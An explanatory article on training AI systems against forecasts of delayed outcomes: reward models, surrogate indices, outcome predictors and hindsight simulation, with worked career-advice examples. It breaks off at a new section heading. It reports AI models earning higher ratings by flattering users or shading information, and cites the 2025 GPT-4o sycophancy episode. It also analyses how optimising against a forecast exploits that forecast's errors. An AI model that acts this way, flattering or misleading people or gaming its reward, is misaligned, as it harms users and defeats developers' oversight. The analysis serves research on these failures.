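# Predicted and simulated consequences as substitutes for delayed real outcomes in AI training

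## Why outcomes arrive late and what is used in their place

Many AI systems learn by acting and receiving a score. For a sum or a short program, the score can come within seconds. For advice about a career, a medical treatment or a business plan, the score should depend on what happens to the person afterwards, which can take months or years to find out. Developers cannot delay training that long, so they score the action on its predicted consequences instead. The system then learns to do whatever raises that predicted score.

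A *policy* is the rule by which a system picks an action in a given situation. For a language model, the policy is the set of probabilities it gives to possible responses to a prompt. A *reward* is a number that measures how good an action was, and *reinforcement learning* is a family of methods that adjust a policy to earn more reward on average. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how this works for ChatGPT. The model writes responses to a prompt, OpenAI rates them with a mixture of reward signals, and an update makes the higher-rated responses more likely and the lower-rated ones less likely.

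Most of what people want from an assistant comes with no ready-made reward. *Reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF) builds one out of human comparisons. People look at two responses to the same prompt and pick the better one. Developers then train a second network, the *reward model*, to predict those picks. *Efficient Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback via Bayesian Preference Inference* (2025) gives the standard form, for a prompt x and responses A and B:

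P(people prefer A to B) = σ(r(x, A) − r(x, B))

Here r is the reward model's score and σ is the logistic function, which turns the difference in scores into a probability. Equal scores give a 50% probability that a person picks A, and a one-point lead for A gives about 73%. Reinforcement learning then uses r as its reward, so training can continue without a person reading every response. *Statistical and Algorithmic Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2025) notes that even these quick comparisons can be expensive and slow to collect at scale. They also compare only pieces of text that nobody has yet acted on.

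### A course now, a job in a year

Suppose a user who wants to change careers asks an assistant which training course to take: bookkeeping, web programming or care work. The assistant recommends one. The recommendation succeeds if the user holds a suitable job a year later.

The delay alone rules out ordinary training on that result. Reinforcement learning proceeds in rounds, and each round needs scores for the responses that the current policy has just produced. If each round takes a year, ten rounds take ten years. Companies can update their models much faster. OpenAI said in May 2025 that it had released five major updates to GPT‑4o in the year or so since launch. The first results on the original model's career advice would have arrived after those updates.

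Collecting real outcomes also takes work, because somebody has to find the user again and ask about the job. Mitchell, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) point out in *Long-term Measurements* that participants drop out of long controlled studies, and that those who stay may behave differently because they know researchers are logging their conversations. Trial and error would harm users, because the assistant could learn that a course is bad only by sending real people on it, and they would lose the fee and the year.

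Usually, though, nobody records the outcome. Anderson, Kumar and colleagues (2026) observe in *Position* that platforms rarely learn whether a conversation helped with the problem that brought the user there. A record of the outcome would not settle whether the conversation helped, because long-run outcomes are hard to trace to a particular model behaviour when so much else affects a person's life (Denton, Davani and colleagues, 2026, *Alignment Myopia in Generative AI*). The user may have found work through a cousin, for example. A record also cannot show how the same user would have fared on the other two courses.

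*Stayin' Aligned Over Time* (Gebreegziabher, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports a small field trial of a browser extension that collects later judgements. The extension asks users to rate a chatbot conversation as soon as it ends. If it later detects a related event, such as a booking confirmation in the user's email, it asks whether they would now rate the conversation differently. Job and career advice was among the nine topics it tracked. Over two weeks, eight participants produced 182 conversations, of which 71 had a follow-up. Ratings of trust changed between the two moments (p = 0.045), mostly downward, but with eight people this is weak evidence at best. The later event also does not establish that the user acted on the advice, and a two-week trial cannot show how users would judge it after a year.

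### Four places where a forecast enters

Some notation makes the substitution exact. Let Y be the *true outcome*, what actually happens as a result of the action. In the course example Y is 1 if the user holds a suitable job after a year and 0 if not. Let Ŷ (read "Y-hat") be the forecast that training uses in its place, the *stand-in*. The *forecast error* is the difference:

e = Ŷ − Y

A positive e means that the forecast was too favourable. If Ŷ is 0.7, e is −0.3 when the user finds a job and 0.7 when the user does not. Individual errors are unavoidable when the outcome is yes or no, and they do no harm if they average to zero. If a hundred users each get a forecast of 0.7 and only 55 have jobs a year later, the average error is 0.15, and the forecasts are too favourable for that group.

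Developers can bring Ŷ into training at four points, which differ in how much has already happened when the forecast is made. One is a few weeks or months after the recommendation, when early measurements show whether the user enrolled, attended most classes and passed the first test. A statistical model can combine several such measurements into a *surrogate index*, a prediction of the result at twelve months. Another is before anyone has acted on the recommendation. Here developers can use an *outcome predictor*, a model trained or prompted to output the expected true outcome of an action. It takes the user's history and the proposed course and returns a probability of employment, based only on past cases because this one has no results yet.

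Forecasts are also used partway through a task. Career advice may run over many conversations, and training requires a way to tell whether the third one helped or hurt. A *value critic* estimates the total future reward from the unfinished state, and a change in its estimate can be used to credit or blame the latest step. Finally, forecasts can inform raters. In *hindsight simulation*, a model generates a plausible account of the user's following year, which the rater sees before giving a judgement.

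### The forecast inside a rating

A developer who uses none of these devices and instead asks people which answer is better still relies on forecasts. A person who rates career advice on the spot has to guess where the advice will lead, and that guess affects the rating but is not recorded.

Marklund and Van Roy (2024), in *Choice Between Partial Trajectories*, make this precise with a robot on a grid. The robot should reach a treasure quickly, and it loses one point per step. A person compares two fragments of its path. Fragment A takes one step and ends at the left edge; fragment B takes two steps. A has the higher score so far, −1 against −2, but two people with the same goal can choose differently if they disagree about what happens next. Someone who thinks the left edge is a dead end will prefer B, while someone who thinks the grid wraps round, so that the robot reappears on the right,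 will prefer A.

On this model, a person scores an unfinished sequence of T steps as

r(s₀, a₀) + … + r(s_{T−1}, a_{T−1}) + V(s_T)

where s and a are the states and actions along the way, r is the reward for each step, and V(s_T) is the person's own estimate of everything that will follow from the last state. The r terms express goals and V expresses beliefs. Marklund and Van Roy prove that a learner which fits r and V separately can recover the person's goals even when the beliefs are false. The proof needs two assumptions: that some reward function captures the person's preferences over complete futures, and that the person's choices between fragments match those preferences as applied to the futures that the person imagines.

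The usual reward model for a chatbot gives each response a single score that combines goals and beliefs. If raters wrongly believe that local employers are short of web programmers, they will favour the programming course, and the reward model will learn to score it higher.

The robot in the grid does not contribute to the person's mistake, but an assistant does, because much of what the rater knows about the courses comes from it. *RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) defines the *foresight value* of a conversation as the benefit the person expects from it, given what they believe when it ends. The assistant's output shapes those beliefs, so it can earn a better rating either by recommending a better course or by describing the same course more warmly and leaving out how many students drop out. A rater cannot tell which it did when giving a *foresight rating*, before the consequences are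 known, but has a better chance when giving a *hindsight rating*, after real or simulated consequences.

Something like this seems to have happened in a widely used product. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT‑4o whose training included an additional reward signal from users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. The model began to flatter people, validate their doubts and urge impulsive actions. Tests had looked good because the small number of users who tried the update seemed to like it. OpenAI began to withdraw it within days and conceded in its first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback". OpenAI later blamed a combination of changes that together weakened the main reward signal, which had held flattery in check, and did not separate out the effect of the thumbs signal. Neither account reports how users' lives went afterwards.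 The episode is evidence that instant approval can differ from a developer's considered judgement, but that is weaker than evidence about Y.

### Calls to train on long-term benefit

In three position papers from 2026, researchers ask developers to aim for the later outcome directly. Denton and colleagues at Google use the term *alignment myopia* for training on immediate preferences with too little attention to what follows. They want developers to account for a user's cognitive capacity, social health, emotional well-being, and identity and agency. One study they cite followed cancer specialists for a year and found that early productivity gains came with a gradual loss of expertise, which ratings at the end of each session would have missed.

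Anderson and colleagues make a narrower proposal. They argue that providers should offer at least one opt-in mode trained and evaluated for long-term well-being, and leave the default unchanged for tasks such as coding and summaries. They suggest measuring regret, clarity and progress towards the user's own goals, with follow-ups days or weeks later and established questionnaires such as the Satisfaction with Life Scale. They also rank three possible training signals by cost. The cheapest signals are features of a single reply that psychologists associate with well-being, such as whether it invites the user to consider another person's perspective. Models that predict a conversation's eventual outcome from its first part are more expensive. The most expensive signal is a comparison of whole conversations by how things turned out, and it is the only one of the three that uses observed outcomes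 instead of a forecast.

Mitchell and colleagues focus on the missing infrastructure: measures of how people change through using chatbots, datasets that span long periods, and training methods that can use both. One of their suggestions is to estimate a person's score on a psychological scale from the person's writing instead of using a questionnaire. This estimate is again a Ŷ, a prediction used in place of the long-term measurement, and they warn that without proper validation it is only a weak approximation.

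None of the three papers presents a model trained in the way it recommends, and there are serious objections to the whole idea. Long follow-up can turn into surveillance. Somebody also has to decide what counts as a benefit. In the course example, "suitable" could mean better paid, more secure, or closer to what the user enjoys. *From Delegates to Trustees* (Fulay, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) provides some evidence on this point. It tested language models that predicted votes on policy questions, either by copying people's expressed preferences or by giving weight to their long-term interests. The predictions that weighed long-term interests were closer to expert consensus where one existed, but on contested topics they shifted towards the models' own default opinions. Anderson and colleagues answer the charge of paternalism with user choice and the right to overrule the assistant, though they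 grant that defaults and labels can still steer people. On measurement, they reply that the current practice of training on engagement and approval also affects long-run outcomes, and that nobody audits how.

Denton and colleagues recount how recommender platforms that had optimised for clicks and likes turned to "long-term value", which they then mostly measured by whether users kept coming back. Retention covers a longer period than a click, but it is still a stand-in, and it can be high because users are addicted. *Goodhart's law* is the general warning that a measure tends to stop being a good measure once people make it their target.

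In the notation above, Ŷ = Y + e, and training acts only on Ŷ. Ŷ can rise because more users find suitable jobs, or because the forecasts become too favourable while job outcomes stay the same or even decline. The second case is called *exploitation*. A forecaster's good record on past recommendations does not establish whether raising Ŷ will also raise Y, because training changes which recommendations the assistant makes, and the forecaster may never have seen cases like the new ones.

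## Predicting the late outcome from early measurements

The surrogate index predicts a late result from early measurements, such as attendance and a first test. It grew out of clinical trials, where survival can take years to observe. Athey, Chetty, Imbens and Kang set it out in 2019 as a way to compare treatments, and *Targeting for long-term outcomes* (Yang, Eckles and colleagues, 2020) extended it to choosing who should get which treatment. Online platforms now use it to choose between versions of a product.

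### How the index works

The method joins two sets of data. Past records hold people's background characteristics X (age, schooling, work history), their early signals S and their final outcome Y. The new experiment holds X, S and the treatment A, which here is the version of the assistant that each user got, but Y is still missing. The developer first fits a model on the past records that predicts Y from S and X:

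Ŷ = E[Y | S, X], estimated on the past records

The expression on the right is the average outcome among people with those signals and that background, and any regression or machine-learning method can estimate it. The developer then applies the fitted model to every person in the new experiment, averages the predictions within each treatment arm, and subtracts:

estimated effect = average Ŷ under the new version − average Ŷ under the old version

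Suppose a developer randomly assigns 200 users, 100 to each version of the assistant, and checks on them after three months. The example leaves out X to keep the arithmetic short.

| Position at three months | Share of past users in this position who had a job at twelve months | Users of the old version | Users of the new version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attending, passed the first test | 70% | 40 | 55 |
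| Attending, failed the first test | 40% | 30 | 25 |
| Dropped out | 20% | 30 | 20 |

The old version scores 0.40 × 0.70 + 0.30 × 0.40 + 0.30 × 0.20 = 0.46, and the new version scores 0.525 by the same calculation. The estimated effect is a gain of 6.5 percentage points, and this estimate is available nine months before anyone can count the jobs.

One early measurement is rarely enough to predict the late outcome. A treatment can affect the outcome in several ways, and each measurement contains noise, so a combination of measurements usually predicts better than the best single measurement.

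### What has to be true

Under three assumptions, the average Ŷ in each arm equals that arm's eventual average outcome. Below, ⫫ means "is independent of", | means "given", and S(a) and Y(a) are the signals and the outcome that a person would have under treatment a.

*Unconfounded treatment* means that the people in different arms do not differ beforehand in ways that X misses, and that everyone has some chance of getting each treatment:

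A ⫫ (S(a), Y(a)) | X, with 0 < P(A = a | X) < 1

Random assignment guarantees it. If users pick the version themselves, the more determined ones may choose the new version, and they would have passed the test more often anyway.

*Surrogacy* means that the treatment tells nothing more about the outcome once S and X are known:

A ⫫ Y | S, X, in the experiment

The statistician R. L. Prentice stated this condition for clinical trials in 1989. In the example, it requires that users who pass the test have the same chance of a job whichever version advised them. Suppose the new version tends to recommend courses whose certificates local employers ignore, so that only 50% of its users who pass find work. Its true job rate is then 0.415, 4.5 points below the old version's 0.46, but the index still shows a gain of 6.5 points.

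*Comparability* means that the same signals and background go with the same outcomes in both sets of data:

P(Y | S, X, experiment) = P(Y | S, X, past records)

A recession would make the prediction wrong. If passers' chances fall to 50% under both versions, the true rates are 0.38 and 0.415. The new version is still better, but by 3.5 points instead of 6.5. Changes in measurement can cause similar errors, for example if the course provider makes the first test easier after the past records end.

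In an experiment that assigns treatment by coin toss, the assumptions enter one at a time. The average Ŷ in arm a is

E[ E[Y | S, X, past records] | A = a ]

= E[ E[Y | S, X, experiment] | A = a ], by comparability

= E[ E[Y | S, X, A = a, experiment] | A = a ], by surrogacy

= E[Y | A = a], because the average of the group averages is the overall average

= E[Y(a)], by unconfounded treatment.

The developer controls only random assignment. Nobody can check surrogacy directly in the new experiment, because the check needs Y. Yang and colleagues call comparability a very strong assumption that is often not exactly true. They prove that a weaker condition is enough for choosing between treatments, namely that the predicted difference between two treatments has the right sign for every kind of person. The worthless certificates in the example fail this condition, but the recession meets it because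 it shrinks the gain without reversing it.

### When the signal improves and the outcome worsens

Statisticians call it the *surrogate paradox* when a treatment improves the early signal but harms the outcome that the signal was supposed to predict.

The best-known case is the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial, which studied heart attack survivors with frequent extra heartbeats that start in the lower chambers. It tested whether drugs that suppress these beats would prevent deaths from irregular heart rhythm. Patients entered the randomised comparison only after one of the drugs had suppressed their extra beats, so the treatment had already worked by the early measure. After ten months on average, 63 of the 755 patients on the drugs encainide or flecainide had died (8.3%), against 26 of the 743 on placebo (3.5%), according to the medical digest Journal Watch. Deaths from irregular rhythm,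 which the drugs were supposed to prevent, increased most with the drugs. *Flecainide in Structural Heart Disease*, a 2026 review, puts the risk of such deaths at 3.6 times that on placebo (95% confidence interval 1.7 to 7.9). The American College of Cardiology's *The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial* (2010) concludes that doctors should no longer follow strategies designed solely to suppress these beats.

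A surrogate index built on the count of extra beats would have favoured the drugs if, in the past records, patients with fewer extra beats had lived longer. More data of the same kind would not have helped, because records of untreated patients could not have shown what happens when a drug lowers the count. Even measured outcomes may not apply to other populations. The 2026 review cautions that doctors have since applied the trial's result to many other forms of heart disease, although the trial enrolled only patients who had recently had a heart attack.

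The paradox can also arise when the treatment works entirely through the early signal. Bibaut, Kallus and Lal (2024), in *Nonparametric Jackknife Instrumental Variable Estimation and Confounding Robust Surrogate Indices*, point out that surrogacy requires that the signals carry the whole effect of the treatment and that no unmeasured cause influences both the signals and the outcome. In the course example, motivation could be such a cause, since motivated users pass tests and find jobs more often. Suppose the new version tutors people for the first test. A user who passed without tutoring was probably quite motivated, while a user who passed with it may not have been. Among users who passed, which version they used is therefore evidence about their motivation, and so about their chances of finding a job. Surrogacy fails even though tutoring has no separate effect on employment.

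Their example is a streaming service. People with more free time watch more and are also less likely to cancel, so past records exaggerate how much extra viewing keeps people subscribed. In extreme cases, the predicted direction of the effect is also wrong. For example, a change might add five hours of monthly viewing for the 80% of subscribers who are loyal and remove one hour for the 20% who are wavering. Average viewing, the early signal, would rise by 3.8 hours. But if the loyal subscribers would have stayed anyway and the wavering ones now cancel slightly more often, the service would lose subscribers.

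### Correcting for hidden causes

Companies that run many experiments have a way round this. In each past experiment, chance decided who got the treatment, so differences between arms do not reflect free time or motivation. Bibaut, Kallus and colleagues (2023), in *Long-Term Causal Inference with Imperfect Surrogates using Many Weak Experiments*, use the past arms to find a function h of the early signals whose average matches the average outcome in every arm:

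E[Y − h(S) | A] = 0

Fitting h by regressing the arms' average outcomes on their average signals gives a biased estimate when the experiments have small effects. An arm that by chance contains many keen users will show both high signals and good outcomes, and the regression will treat this correlation as an effect of the signal on the outcome. Splitting each arm at random and taking the signals from one part and the outcomes from the other avoids this error, because the two parts receive the same treatment but contain different users. In the simplest version of the method, the hidden cause must add to the outcome separately from the signal, so that an extra hour of viewing does as much for busy people as for idle ones. The method also requires a set of past experiments that ran long enough to record Y.

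Hung and Chen (2026), in *The Proximal Surrogate Index*, deal with the harder case in which the past records do not show who got which treatment. They replace the missing hidden cause U with two imperfect traces of it. One, W, is a noisy measure of U that neither the treatment nor the early signals affect, such as an ability test taken before a training programme. The other, Z, relates to U but has no further connection with the outcome once S, X and U are fixed; they suggest a survey of confidence in job search after the training. The method looks for a function h that satisfies

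E[Y | Z, S, X] = E[h(W, S, X) | Z, S, X] in the past records

and then uses h in the new experiment as the index. Z serves to work out how far U distorts the link between signals and outcome, and W carries the correction over to the new sample.

Surrogacy and comparability now need to hold only among people with the same U, but the method adds other assumptions. U and X together must account for all the confounding. W and Z must contain enough information about U, W must relate to U in the same way in both samples, and a suitable h must exist. The method still requires that the treatment affect the outcome only through the measured signals. No record contains both the treatment and the late outcome, so no calculation could detect an effect that bypasses those signals.

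Hung and Chen tested the method on Job Corps, a large randomised trial of job training for disadvantaged young people in the United States. They split the participants at random into two halves and hid the late outcome in one half and the treatment in the other. They then estimated the effect on weekly earnings in the fourth year from earnings and employment in years two and three. The randomised comparison gives a gain of $15.30 a week. The ordinary surrogate index gave $7.05, and the proximal index gave $16.43. The ordinary estimate was too low, probably because people earn less while they train. In the past records, low early earnings often indicate low ability, so the index underestimated the benefit of time spent training. An assistant that recommends a year of study could be unfairly penalised in the same way.

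The result is encouraging but not strong. The proximal estimate has a standard error of $7.92, so its 95% interval runs from about $1 to $32, which includes the ordinary index's estimate. The random split made the two halves comparable, so the exercise could not test whether the method works when applied to a different population. The choice of traces is also questionable, because Z (whether English was the participant's mother tongue) could well affect later pay directly.

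### Tests against outcomes that later arrived

The largest published check, *Evaluating the Surrogate Index as a Decision-Making Tool Using 200 A/B Tests* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2023), examined 1,098 treatment arms at Netflix. A/B tests are randomised comparisons of product versions, in this case personalisation algorithms. The outcome was a daily measure averaged over 63 days. The index used linear regression to predict this average from the first 14 daily values, with weights learned either from the same users before the test or from a similar test.

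The index and direct measurement led to the same statistical conclusion in about 95% of cases. But about 79% of arms showed no significant effect at 63 days, so a rule that always predicted "no effect" would have agreed with direct measurement that often. (The reported figures are slightly inconsistent, because the index found no effect in 86.5% of arms, which would limit agreement to 92.5%.) The arms worth launching are a stricter test. Of the arms the index would have launched, 79% had a significant benefit at 63 days, and the index identified 65% of all arms with such a benefit. It never favoured an arm that direct measurement showed to be significantly harmful.

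Zhang and colleagues argue that faster testing makes up for the missed improvements. At 65% recall, a company needs about 53% more two-week tests to collect the same gains, while the shorter cycle could raise its testing capacity by up to 300%. Their argument depends on extra tests costing little and the additional ideas being as good as the old ones. The prediction task was also fairly easy. The first 14 days make up more than a fifth of the 63-day average, so the index already contained part of the outcome it was predicting, and two months is a short time to predict ahead compared with a career.

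Yang and colleagues studied a harder problem: which newspaper subscribers should get a discount. In August 2018 they cut the price of a digital subscription to *The Boston Globe* from $6.93 to $4.99 a week for eight weeks for 806 subscribers in a sample of about 45,000, giving higher odds to those who seemed likely to cancel. Their index used six months of revenue and the number of articles read in each of 20 sections of the website. They used the index to learn a discount policy. After 18 months they could learn a second policy from actual revenue and compare the two.

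The index policy and the policy learned from real revenue agreed on 72% of subscribers. The index policy earned $8 less per subscriber, with a 95% interval from $24 less to $5 more. Policies trained on early revenue alone did not detectably beat the newspaper's existing practice of offering no discounts, so predicting late revenue was worthwhile. An index built on a single month of signals also failed to beat that practice, which makes sense because the discount had not yet expired, so nobody had reacted to the return of the full price.

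Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating for the Long Term*, note that the newspaper comparison had low statistical power. It found no difference, but it could have missed a real one. The headline gain of $4–5 million over three years is a projection from the index, since the check against real revenue covered only 18 months of the first experiment.

Sigerson and colleagues report on a one-day workshop of 26 specialists from 15 online platforms and four universities. Participants mostly agreed that treatments seldom have opposite effects in the short and long run. They said such reversals are concentrated in changes to content quality, aggressive charging in games, and some pricing experiments. When YouTube ranked "trashy" videos lower, watch time was down 0.5% after three weeks but above the comparison group's after three months. Facebook removed several quality filters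 for a random group of users, whose activity by most measures was higher after a month and lower after two years. Chatbot advice may resemble these cases more than it resembles a routine layout change, because its quality often becomes clear only when someone uses it.

Workshop participants expected hidden causes to bias any index learned from ordinary records. In a 21-month advertising experiment on Pandora, an internet radio service, various methods based on such records often misjudged the long-run effect and sometimes got its sign wrong. The error margins on index estimates also tend to be too narrow, because they do not allow for the assumptions being wrong. For many purposes the short-run value of the target metric was hard to beat, and participants preferred it to elaborate models that nobody could explain. Their firmest conclusion was that nothing replaces a well-run long experiment,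 even for checking an index. The workshop's conclusions are expert opinion from companies that mostly care about retention and revenue, and participants said that systematic public evidence on reversals is scarce.

### Judging treatments and optimising against the index

Netflix engineers designed the algorithms and then used the index to evaluate them. Reinforcement learning would use the index as the reward. The difference matters because surrogacy is a claim about particular treatments. Evidence that A ⫫ Y | S, X held for last year's treatments covers only the ways those treatments moved the signals, and a new action can move the same signals in another way.

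One workshop participant gave an example of what Sigerson and colleagues call "metric gaming". In past experiments, users active on day 7 were also more likely to be active on day 60. A team can raise its day-7 figure by sending everyone a notification every seven days, but a visit prompted by a notification doesn't indicate the interest that used to bring people back.

In the course example, an assistant trained on the index would learn to raise the number of users who pass the first test. Suppose it finds a course with a very easy test, which 90 of 100 users pass, while five fail and five drop out. The index is 0.90 × 0.70 + 0.05 × 0.40 + 0.05 × 0.20 = 0.66, far above the 0.46 of the old version. If only 30% of those who pass this course find work, the true rate is 0.30. The average forecast error is then 0.36, and the assistant chose the course because of that error. A developer comparing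 two ready-made versions might never come across such a course, but a search through many possible recommendations will tend to find it, because picking the highest score favours actions whose scores are too high.

The *Boston Globe* study shows that optimising against an index can work, but under tight limits. The first policy could only give or withhold one discount. The experiment had already tried both options at random on the same kind of subscriber, so the early signals following each action had been observed. Even so, when Yang and colleagues ran a second experiment with six offers and about 95,000 subscribers, they found signs that the relationships had shifted in a year, and they used only the new data to update the policy. They had kept some random assignment in that experiment in case of such shifts. They also warn that their results may not carry over to very different kinds of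 action, and a language model can produce an almost unlimited range of recommendations.

Long-running experiments provide little data on extreme actions. According to the workshop, teams usually stop a test early when its effect is very large in either direction, so the tests that last long enough to train or check an index mostly involve modest effects. Optimising a policy pushes the signals beyond that range, where the index extrapolates. New measurements of Y for the actions the policy now prefers can reveal the error, but only after the delay the index was meant to avoid.

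An index also cannot score a response until someone has acted on it. Netflix's index needs two weeks of behaviour after each change, and the newspaper's needs six months. Those waits are short enough for choosing which of two versions to release, but a training run that scores thousands of new responses an hour needs a forecast from the response alone.

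## Predicting the result of an action before it is carried out

Outcome predictors score an action before anyone carries it out. They are hard to check on career advice because hardly anyone records how it turned out, so machine-learning research is a better place to test them. Researchers there change how they train or run a model, then measure whether its benchmark score improves. Each experiment takes hours of computing, so forecasts are useful, and anyone with the hardware can check them by running the experiment.

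Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) estimate in *Language Models as AI Research World Models* that a typical experiment in their collection costs about $127 in computing time. Forecasting the results of 16 proposed experiments cost them about $6.30.

### What goes in and what comes out

Three predictors from October 2026 differ mainly in how much of the result they forecast. Wang and colleagues use the language model Claude Opus 5 without changing its weights. The prompt describes the research environment (the reference system, data, budget and metric), the proposed change as code or settings, and past experiments with their results. The model returns one number, the expected gain over the reference system. They call this a *research world model*. A *world model* predicts what happens next, given a situation and an action, and here the action is a change to an experiment.

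In *MLE-World*, Ko, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained a much smaller model, with 4 billion parameters, on 497,056 logged runs of programs that AI agents had written for 17 machine-learning competitions. Given a program, the installed software packages, a summary of the data and the time limit, the model predicts the full record of the run: the type of any error, the text the program would print, its validation score, and whether it would write a file to submit. About 59% of the training programs had crashed or run out of time.

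Lee, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Predict the Reward, Not the World*, train a model to compare two programs without running them. The model, ForeCritic, has 9 billion parameters and learned from 5,000 pairs of programs, each labelled with the one that scored higher when both were run. It takes the task, a data report and two programs, and returns the probability that each would score higher. They call this a *world reward model*.

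The usual purpose of predicting a result is to decide what to run. For example, an agent can write many programs and run only the one with the best predicted score. The prediction can also replace the real score as a training reward, as in the methods WMRL and LM2LM.

### How accurate the forecasts are

| | Wang and colleagues | Ko and colleagues | Lee and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experience supplied | 34 to 536 past records in the prompt | 497,056 runs | 5,000 labelled pairs |
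| Measure | Rank correlation between predicted and real gains, mean of five environments | Share of 1,700 new programs whose printed output matched the prediction | Share of 12,438 new pairs with the right winner |
| Result | 0.77 | 77.9% | 79.4% |
| Language models without that experience | 0.51 | 41.1% at best | 53–62% |
| Simple baseline | 0.60 (ridge regression) | 28.0% (copy the record of the most similar program) | None |
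| New environments | 0.73, against 0.63 without records | 53.3%, against 42.1% for a prompted model | 70.3%, against 63.7% for a prompted model |

The results are on different scales, so they do not show which design is best, but they all show that experience with real runs helps. In one of Wang and colleagues' environments, raising the model's reasoning effort from the lowest to the highest setting improved the rank correlation from 0.61 to 0.65, while adding past records at the lowest setting raised it to 0.89. Among the 13 language models they tested there, the weakest with records outperformed the strongest without them.

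Some of MLE-World's accuracy comes from general information about the tasks. MLE-World predicts within 5% of the real validation score for 78.1% of programs, but a rule that always predicts the typical score for a competition does so for 55.2%. The model does best when the outcome is visible in the code, and it predicted every syntax error in the test. It was weakest on timeouts, which depend on how long training will take. Some error is also unavoidable because results vary between identical runs. In Wang and colleagues' mathematics environment, 21 repeats of the reference experiment had a standard deviation of 0.59 percentage points, and their forecasts were off by 0.91 points on average.

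Transfer to new environments is less well established. Wang and colleagues tested it only between five similar setups for training small language models from scratch. Even there, records from past experiments could be misleading. A variant of the Muon optimiser had helped in most environments, so a nearest-neighbour method, which copies the results of similar past experiments, predicted a gain of 0.018 in a new one. But the reference system there already used Muon, and the change made the score worse by 0.036. Without any records, the language model predicted that the score would get worse by 0.035, presumably because it could take the existing setup into account.

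MLE-World lost about 25 points on three competitions that Ko and colleagues had left out of its training. ForeCritic's lead on new tasks was measured on only 91 pairs of programs and is not statistically significant.

The forecasts did help agents that used them, although the evidence is rough. With 12 hours per task, an agent guided by MLE-World reached a mean leaderboard percentile between 47.1 and 52.1, depending on how it used the predictions, against 45.4 for the same agent without them. The unguided agent had no access to the half-million past runs, and Ko and colleagues did not test whether access alone would have raised its score as much. ForeCritic cut the mean time per task by a factor of 4.4 to 7.5 in three agents, with mean scores about the same or higher. Those scores are hard to interpret because they average ten metrics, and higher is better for some but lower is better for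 others. Each task was also run only once.

### Ranking matters more than average error

Suppose a predictor overrates each of 100 courses of action by 20 percentage points. Its average error is 20 points, but it still ranks the best course first. Another predictor is exactly right about 99 courses but overrates the worst by 90 points. Its average error is only 0.9 points, yet it may recommend the worst course every time.

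Reinforcement learning often has the same property. In GRPO, a common method for language models, the system samples several responses to one prompt and computes for each

A = (r − mean of r) / standard deviation of r

where r is the reward and A determines whether the response becomes more or less likely. Adding the same amount to every r leaves A unchanged. A forecast error does harm here when it differs between responses, and most of all when it lifts a bad response above a good one.

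Wang and colleagues measured both kinds of accuracy. To measure the accuracy of the choice, they let each method pick 3 of 16 proposed experiments and computed the *regret*, which is the gain of the best experiment available minus the gain of the best one picked. In one environment, using records from elsewhere raised the average error slightly, from 0.0079 to 0.0086 bits per byte (a measure of how well a model predicts text), but reduced the regret from 0.0016 to 0.0006.

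The opposite happened in an environment where the aim was to make a model generate text faster. The research world model's average error was 1.34 tokens per second, against 13.18 for the nearest-neighbour method, yet its regret was higher (2.53 against 1.62). A likely explanation is that settings which damage the text-generating model's predictions too much are scored as zero speed. Failing to predict one of these zeros adds a very large error, but picking the best experiment depends on telling several good settings apart. The research world model also had the better rank correlation over all proposals (0.88 against 0.62), so a ranking can be good overall and still be wrong about the top proposals, which are the ones an optimiser selects from.

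Ranking programs by their chance of winning can also favor one with a lower average score. Lee and colleagues give the example of a program that always scores 0.6 and a rival that scores 0.61 with probability 0.51 and 0 otherwise. The rival wins more often, but its average score is 0.31. ForeCritic was trained on which program won, but not by how much, so an agent rewarded for its probability of winning could learn to favor programs like the rival.

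### Does predicting the run add anything?

Lee and colleagues argue that an agent choosing between programs gains nothing from a prediction of how they will run. Let I be everything the predictor receives, here the task and the candidate programs. Let Yₖ be the true outcome of candidate k, and let Qₖ = E[Yₖ | I] be its expected value given that information. A world model generates an imagined run from I and then picks a candidate, choosing k with probability πₖ. The imagined run contains no evidence from reality beyond I. Once I is fixed, the pick is therefore independent of the real outcomes, and the expected outcome of the pick is

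E[Y of the pick | I] = Σₖ πₖQₖ ≤ maxₖ Qₖ

because a weighted average cannot exceed its largest term. A model that goes straight to the candidate with the highest Qₖ reaches this maximum. Longer reasoning or a larger model cannot raise the limit. Running a candidate on a small sample of the data could, but that is a real experiment and brings new evidence.

They add that predicting the run can do harm, because a model trained to reproduce a whole log may fit the parts that do not matter. In their constructed example, a log has one entry for success and ten irrelevant entries, and the model is so limited that it must use a single rate for all eleven. Program A succeeds 80% of the time, and its irrelevant entries are positive 10% of the time. Program B succeeds 30% of the time, and its irrelevant entries are positive 90% of the time. The fitted rates are (0.8 + 10 × 0.1)/11 = 0.16 for A and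 (0.3 + 10 × 0.9)/11 = 0.85 for B, so the model always picks B, the worse program.

The proof is sound, but it covers less than the paper's title suggests because it compares ideal decision rules. Lee and colleagues acknowledge that only experiments can show which route gets closer to the limit with real models. Their own experiments do not settle this, because ForeCritic was trained on real results and its main competitors were general models that were not. The comparison shows that training on real runs helps. Testing whether skipping the simulated run also helps would require a world model trained on the same real runs.

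Ko and colleagues found that predictions helped a language-model judge choose among four candidate programs. The mean percentile of the chosen program rose from 13.0 to 15.4 when the judge also saw MLE-World's predicted output. This does not contradict the proof, because the judge was far from ideal and the predictions contained some of what MLE-World had learned from half a million runs. Predictions helped more when the agent combined the candidates into a new program, raising the mean percentile from 14.0 to 20.6. The proof does not apply to that task because it involves writing something new, and a predicted error message can show what to repair.

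The proof also assumes that the reward is already defined. Lee and colleagues had a test score for every program, so they could use a fixed rule to turn each result into a number. Someone judging career advice has no such rule. A rater cannot tell from a forecast of 0.6 for the bookkeeping course whether the likely job is secure, how well it pays or whether the user would hate it. Raters need to see a description of the user's next year, which two people with different priorities could reasonably judge differently. To train a reward-only model for career advice, developers would first need many past cases that somebody had scored, and every later forecast would reflect that person's values.

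### Why a good record may not last

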